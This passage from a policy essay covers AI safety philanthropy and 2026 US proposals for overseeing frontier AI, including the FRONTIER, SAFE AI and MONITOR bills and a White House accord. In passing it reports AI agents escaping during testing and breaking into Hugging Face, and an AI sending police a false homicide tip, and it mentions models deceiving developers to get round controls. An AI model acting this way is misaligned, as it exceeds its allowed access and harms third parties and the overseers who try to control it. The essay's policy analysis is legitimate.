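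A small share would be enough to change the field. If donors gave 5 percent of Berger's $40 billion a year to AI safety, it would get $2 billion, more than Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026. At Reich's 1.5 percent spending rate, the same share would be only $300 million.

### From a pledge to a payment

A promised share must go through several steps before it funds a researcher. The owner transfers it to a charity or fund, which sells it, then somebody chooses a project, and the project receives the money. Newspapers usually report the promise, which may not be fully kept. OpenAI's original donors, for example, delivered only a fraction of the $1 billion they had pledged.

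Money is most likely to stall in donor-advised funds, accounts with no deadline for spending. Reich said wealth advisers were already marketing these accounts to newly rich Anthropic employees. Berger was less worried because he understood that they pay out around 20 percent of their assets a year on average, far more than foundations do. Reich replied that the industry publishes no figures for individual accounts.

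That is a good reply, because an average of 20 percent could mean that every donor gives away a fifth of an account each year, or that one donor in five empties an account within months while the other four leave theirs untouched. Young employees with demanding jobs and no experience of giving could easily be among those who leave the money there.

The OpenAI Foundation has owned its shares since 2025, so it does not need to persuade anyone to sign them over. In January, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) described it as the largest non-profit in the United States. The foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than half a percent of what its shares were worth in May. Under the 5 percent rule, a private foundation of that size would have to pay out about $11 billion a year. The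 rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is legally still a public charity, although Berger expects the rule to apply eventually.

### Evaluators who live on AI shares

Coefficient Giving funded Redwood, which OpenAI called in to investigate after its agents broke out in July. No government ordered or paid for the inquiry. When Smith asked whether such groups would exist without philanthropy, Berger said that this one clearly would not, and added that you "don't necessarily want" the companies regulating themselves.

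*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that if AI fortunes pay for the next wave of evaluators, independent scrutiny becomes "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year and gets 70 percent of it from donors who each give a fixed fraction of their AI shares. If those shares lose half their value, the evaluator loses $7 million and has to lay off about a third of its staff.

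This describes a likely future better than it describes Redwood's present position. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Cari Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that over $200 million of the year's money came from donors other than herself and Moskovitz. So most of it came from a couple who first got rich from Facebook. But they also invested early in Anthropic, and many of the donors now joining them will have made their money in AI.

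The harm from a fall in income would depend on why the shares fell. If AI had proved less capable than investors hoped, the world would need fewer evaluators, and the cut would do little harm. If a model had caused a disaster, or a price war had destroyed everyone's profits, the world would need at least as many evaluators as before. In a price war, the companies would probably also be cutting their own safety teams.

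Stan's objection also has a positive side. When AI shares rise because the models are getting more powerful, the money for checking those models rises too, without a legislative vote. A government agency's budget isn't tied to AI share prices in this way.

A conflict of interest may be a more serious problem than a loss of income, because an evaluator funded by AI shares has a reason to avoid findings that would lower their price. If a critical report lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 percent, the seven co-founders would have about $1.1 billion less to give to charity under their pledge, roughly 30 times Redwood's grant.

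Redwood had the opposite conflict of interest, because it investigated OpenAI with money that came mainly from an early investor in OpenAI's chief rival. There is no sign that this affected its work, and OpenAI presumably knew about the funding when it invited Redwood. Berger told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Even so, a finding that hurt OpenAI would be easier to believe from a group whose donors had nothing to gain from it.

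Donors could remove most of the dependence on share prices by selling early and paying in advance. An evaluator that spends $20 million a year could operate indefinitely on an endowment of about $400 million, if the money earned 5 percent above inflation. That is less than 0.5 percent of what Anthropic's founders have pledged. The evaluator would also no longer have to worry about its next grant. But an endowed group can keep doing poor work for decades and nobody can cut off its money, which is the drawback Reich sees in permanent foundations. A five- or six-year grant held in cash would avoid the worst of both problems.

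### Whether the field can use the money

KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that charities began preparing for the money well before most of it had arrived. The essay *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* estimates that around $50 billion a year is coming and argues that the charitable world is not ready for it. Asterisk's editors also expected money to arrive faster than anyone could absorb it.

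Someone has to choose which projects to fund. Reich said that rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be effective, want to finish it in their lifetimes and want hardly any staff, but can usually have only two of the three. Coefficient Giving has about 180 employees and is on course to give away $2 billion in 2026, or $11 million per employee. At that rate, giving away $40 billion a year would take about 3,600 people who can judge grants. Reich proposes that new donors pass their money to organisations that already have such people. Coefficient Giving is the obvious one for AI safety, so following his advice would make the field even more dependent on a single funder's judgement.

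For AI safety alone, choosing which grants to make looks manageable. An extra $2 billion a year would require about 180 more grant-makers. Finding people to do the work would be harder, since $2 billion would pay for 55 grants the size of Redwood's every year, and there are probably not 55 more teams as good as Redwood looking for funding. If funding doubles while the number of capable researchers stays the same, groups will bid against one another for them, and much of the new money will go into higher salaries.

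Non-profits that offered higher salaries could keep people who now leave for the leading companies. Higher pay would also attract mathematicians and security engineers from other fields, though they would take a year or two to become useful. Because of this delay, Coefficient Giving is trying to spend faster, so that there are organisations able to use the larger sums when they come. Berger also thinks cheap, valuable projects will be scarcer once everyone is looking for them.

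Berger hopes that regulators will eventually hire the experts whom philanthropy is training now. That could happen, and it would be one of the best results donors could get. But for the next few years, regulators and philanthropically funded organizations will compete for the same people, and a well-funded institute in California can easily outbid the EU's AI Office. Donors could reduce the harm by paying for secondments, as Open Philanthropy did in Washington, although that again raises the question of whose views the experts bring with them.

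Donors who cannot find a good safety project can give to something else instead of funding a weak one. Reich suggested that undecided donors give to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, because it can use almost any amount and is known to work. This advice suits AI safety better than most causes, because weak safety research can do harm by helping to build stronger models. But waiting for better safety projects has a risk, because the money may be worth much less in five years if Tallinn's forecast is even partly right.

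Ransohoff's plan for the money includes donors, the intermediaries who advise them and the founders of new organisations. Reich mainly criticised it for leaving out government, which has far more money than all of them and is the only one that can make a successful project permanent. Government is also the only one that can compel an AI company to let in the safety evaluators whom donors pay for.

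## 2026: voluntary promises, government orders and bills in Washington

At the start of 2026, the American government had no law designed to force an AI company to admit its inspectors. That year, officials asked companies to cooperate, gave one of them an order under an older law, and then asked again in firmer language. Members of Congress drafted several bills that would have replaced these requests with legal requirements.

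### The June draft and its price

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a roughly 270-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. President Trump had signed his order on voluntary vetting two days earlier. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

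Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* and a supportive opinion piece, Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, describe how the draft would have worked:

1. A developer would publish a safety report before releasing a new frontier model, and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body.
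2. CAISI would license private inspectors, called independent verification organisations. They would monitor the largest developers continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year.
3. If an inspector found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.
4. A developer that broke the rules would pay $1 million per violation.

This is close to Hadfield's regulatory markets, with compulsory private inspectors under a public licence. One practical reason for using them, according to the opinion piece, is that the tests CAISI would need don't exist yet. Some in the industry objected to the plan's "aggressive" auditing. Safety groups were also unhappy, and one told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

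In return, the companies would have got three years of preemption, meaning that the federal law would override state laws on the same subject. They had wanted this since at least 2025, because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. But the states would have lost some safeguards. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by a policy group, notes that the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the California and New York laws put some duties on smaller ones. The federal rules would not have covered a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing. The draft would have counted some near misses as reportable incidents, which the state laws do not, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls.

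In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. His conclusion depends on how much one trusts the federal government to carry out the law. If Congress had passed it and then given CAISI too little money to license any inspectors, the states could have done little about it for three years.

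### The halt of 12 June

Eight days after the draft appeared, the government stopped the sale of two Anthropic models without using any such procedure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline until the end of the month. The letter most likely rested on the 2018 export control act, which was an odd basis for a safety order because a company able to check its users' nationality could have kept selling the same flawed model to Americans.

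Under the Obernolte-Trahan draft, an attorney general would have had to persuade a judge. This could have been quick, since American judges can grant temporary orders within a day, and Anthropic would have had a chance to answer the evidence. But the draft relied on a licensed inspector to find the danger, whereas Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in June. A good law would let officials act on a credible warning from anyone.

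### From a draft to a bill in seven weeks

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier AI part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill has six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The bill was stronger than the draft. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the maximum penalty became $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored a rule for a year could owe $365 million instead of $1 million. State attorneys general who opted in could also enforce the bill. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the bill set a 72-hour deadline for reporting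 incidents, created a public registry and required a yearly check on the auditors' independence.

The sponsors also asked the states to give up less power. According to FAI, a technology think tank, the bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI. It would also have let commerce officials suspend both a model's development and its release. The power to suspend development matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Earlier that week, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

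### Musk's plan for rivals to review one another

On the day the sponsors introduced FRONTIER, The Economist published the interview in which Elon Musk proposed that rival companies review one another's models for a week or two before release, with government as a last resort. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk wanted the reviews to start "immediately" and thought even six months was a long delay.

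The plan's main advantage is speed, because six chief executives could agree to it in a phone call, whereas a bill has to pass both houses of Congress. The plan would also go further than anything the companies do now, since members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about threats but do not show one another unreleased models.

Developers have good reason not to give rivals access to their models. In two weeks, a rival could collect enough of a model's answers to train its own model on them, a practice Musk described in court as standard. The developer could prevent this by limiting how many questions the rival may ask, but that would also make dangerous flaws harder to find.

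A company reviewing a rival's model would lose almost nothing by raising a false alarm. Suppose the model would bring in $200 million a week, and the reviewer reports a doubtful flaw that takes two weeks to investigate. The developer would lose $400 million in sales, and the reviewer may pick up some of those customers. The developer could retaliate when it reviews the rival's next model, so after a few rounds the companies might object to every model or to none. They might also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products.

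Scientific journals manage a similar conflict by having an editor choose the reviewers and decide whether an objection is serious. Musk's plan gives no one that role, so when a developer and a rival disagree about a flaw, the question goes to the government, whose officials Musk thinks are poorly placed to judge it. They would need technical staff to settle the dispute and a law to enforce their decision, though Musk hoped to avoid needing either.

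Peer review before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. Musk recorded the interview before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so he could not have addressed it.

Government experts were already seeing some models early. OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to officials in June, though it called this a short-term step and did not expect it to become standard. Reviews by rivals would usefully supplement such previews, especially if officials could reproduce any flaw a rival reported before anyone delayed a launch.

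### September's warnings

In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for a slower pace. By December Amodei was backing a global pause, but only if China took part, according to Euronews' *Should governments, not AI companies, decide how to deal with AI's threat* (2026).

The condition makes sense in the race game. A company that pauses alone gets 1, but two rivals that pause together get 3 each instead of 2, provided each can see that the other has stopped. Amodei cannot arrange that with China, so he is in effect asking the American government to negotiate it. But an executive who wants a pause and one who never expects to face one could both endorse this position, and they would behave identically until China agreed. Asking what limits each would accept from American law in the meantime would be one way to tell them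 apart.

Senators of both parties responded to the warnings. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" and especially liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside them. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on the pair's AI bill.

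On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate its minimum terms in a letter that ARI (2026) published. The coalition wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine every advanced model, and states to keep the right to go further than Congress. Its members ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. The Future of Life Institute, which began as a research funder with financial help from Musk, also signed.

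The next day, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

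The companies promised four layers of oversight:

- technical controls on their models
- an internal team to monitor safety
- an outside auditor
- a committee of independent directors to review compliance

The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the companies' commitments legally binding.

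Until it does, the Accord contains no penalty for breaking its promises. Consumer protection law might provide one, because the Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company's broken privacy promises as deception. A company that advertised an outside audit but never had one could face a similar case. Nobody has brought such a case over a promise made to a president, and a company could avoid the risk by promising very little.

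The signatories also had reasons to comply that were not in the document. The same administration had tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor in February and had taken its models offline in June, so companies will probably take a request from the White House seriously. But fear of angering the president is a poor substitute for a penalty set by law, because it may depend on how well a company gets on with him. A careless company he likes could have less to fear than a careful one he dislikes.

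### "Not optional"

The Accord faced its first test within three weeks, when Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, replied that companies must report such incidents and repair any harm. VandeHei and Allen called this a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system.

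The task force's demand was also broader than California's. The state's law covers catastrophic risks, so a false tip to the police would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident. If the task force meant what it wrote, the federal government was asking for more than the strictest state did, but had less legal power to enforce it.

Anthropic had disclosed the episode itself, and it received a public warning. Other companies may conclude that keeping quiet is safer. American aviation addresses this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which runs the scheme separately from the aviation regulator. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Congress could offer AI companies the same protection when they report minor incidents, and reserve heavy fines for companies that hide serious ones.

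Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. In June the company had supported a government power to block unsafe releases. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the new draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than under existing law. A new law can have that effect if it replaces vague but broad powers with a narrow procedure. Anthropic's experience in June gave it an understandable reason to want a clear procedure. The company was also five weeks from listing its shares, and investors would have liked the procedure to be narrow.

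### The December deadlines

On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and added dates to their promises. Stan (2026) gives the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company will do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
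| Bring in minimum in-house standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but not one that does the minimum. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have an extra month to write the standards, so an auditor hired in December may have nothing to audit against until the end of January. Because the companies will write their own standards, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a very weak one.

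Each company will also choose its auditor. Financial auditing had a similar weakness. The energy company Enron paid its auditor large consulting fees as well as audit fees before it collapsed in 2001. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, and created a public board to inspect the auditors. The December commitments include no equivalent of either measure, though FRONTIER's yearly check on independence would be a start.

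Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in the March memo that supported blacklisting the company. He may judge Anthropic's safety controls fairly, but the company could reasonably ask for someone else to do it.

### Three bills

Members of Congress proposed stronger legislation that same week. On 2 December Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act, and on 3 December Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan had also revised FRONTIER. None of the three is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws.

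| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Licence needed before release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet government standards |
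| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Approval for each advanced model | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

A licence differs from a power to block mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. Suppose companies finish 20 advanced models in a year and the regulator has enough staff to examine ten. The other ten go on sale unexamined if the regulator has only a power to block, but must wait if every model needs a licence. Licensing is therefore safer with an understaffed regulator, but it keeps ten models from the public while they wait, and most of them may be harmless. It also gives large companies more to gain from capturing the regulator.

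Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In theory, developers submit their models voluntarily, but after what happened in June, few would want to release one over the government's objection. Writing the practice into law would give a company whose model was refused something to appeal against.

SAFE AI's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so the bill covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and rotates them so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face, or anyone harmed by the false tip in Philadelphia, would find it easier to win in court.

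The boldest part of SAFE AI would let CAISI limit the growth of a model's capabilities, or what goes into developing it, and require meaningful human oversight. Officials could use this to ban fully automated AI research, which Tallinn says needs to stop. They would first have to agree on how to measure capability, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief scientists could not do in November.

Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the main duties would begin in December 2028, after the next presidential election. But the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Until the main duties began, the government could stop a model but would have few of the new inspectors and standards it needed to know when to do so. Congress could shorten this gap by starting incident reports and access for evaluators first,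 since neither requires finished standards.

Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law in her office's November announcement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Eighteen months earlier, the House had voted to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The June draft shortened the ban to three years, the July bill limited it to a few subjects, and the leading bills had dropped it by December. A technology trade group was still arguing for a single national standard in late November (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

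Preemption of state laws may return, because the industry and many Republicans would want it in exchange for their support. The July version of FRONTIER, which would have overridden some state laws, had three Republican sponsors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Democrats will have more seats in January, but a bill also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and VandeHei and Allen reported in October that Trump had no interest in new regulations.

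### A ban on superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes much further, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Of the federal proposals, it comes closest to what Tallinn asked for.

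The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalize some existing AI. This is a hard problem for any such ban, because it must take effect before superintelligence exists and so must prohibit abilities that useful products may already have. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Prohibited activities are easier to define than a prohibited level of intelligence, but companies already use AI for much of their programming, so lawmakers would have to decide how much to allow. SAFE AI could achieve a similar result through its regulator, with limits that officials could adjust.

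### Who decides what to keep secret

In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said in a joint statement that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027.

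After the companies' disclosures, the National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography, Hashim and colleagues report. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the Americans and confirmed it was valid, according to The Record. Everyone else who relies on the affected algorithms, including banks and hospitals in other countries, had to trust what the two companies and two governments said.

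The companies were probably right to withhold the methods for now. When researchers find a flaw in one firm's software, they usually tell the firm and give it time to fix the flaw before publishing. But no single firm can fix a flaw in a widely used algorithm for everyone, and thousands of organisations must replace the algorithm themselves.

But secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could. If four other teams are capable of it and each has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in any month, the chance that none succeeds within seven months, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have switched, is 0.95^28, or about 24 percent. Over three years, a short time for a hospital to replace its equipment, that chance falls to less than one in a thousand. Users therefore need to know soon which algorithms to replace, even if the methods stay secret.

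Sam Altman says the American government should decide how AI companies handle such flaws, Euronews reports. He is right that two companies should not decide alone. They have rivals, customers and share prices to think about, and nobody elected them to choose which governments learn about the flaws first.

The American government has a conflict of interest too. The National Security Agency protects American communications and also breaks into other people's, so it can gain from a weakness that stays secret. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use. In April 2017, hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a month later criminals used the tool in an attack that disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix by then, but many hospitals had not installed it.

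The decision would be safer with a civilian agency whose only job is defence, advised by outside cryptographers with no stake in either company. The agency could let the discoverers keep their methods secret but set a date for naming the affected algorithms. Intelligence agencies would have to argue openly within government for any delay. Allied governments would also need a role, because their citizens use the same algorithms but cannot vote in US elections.
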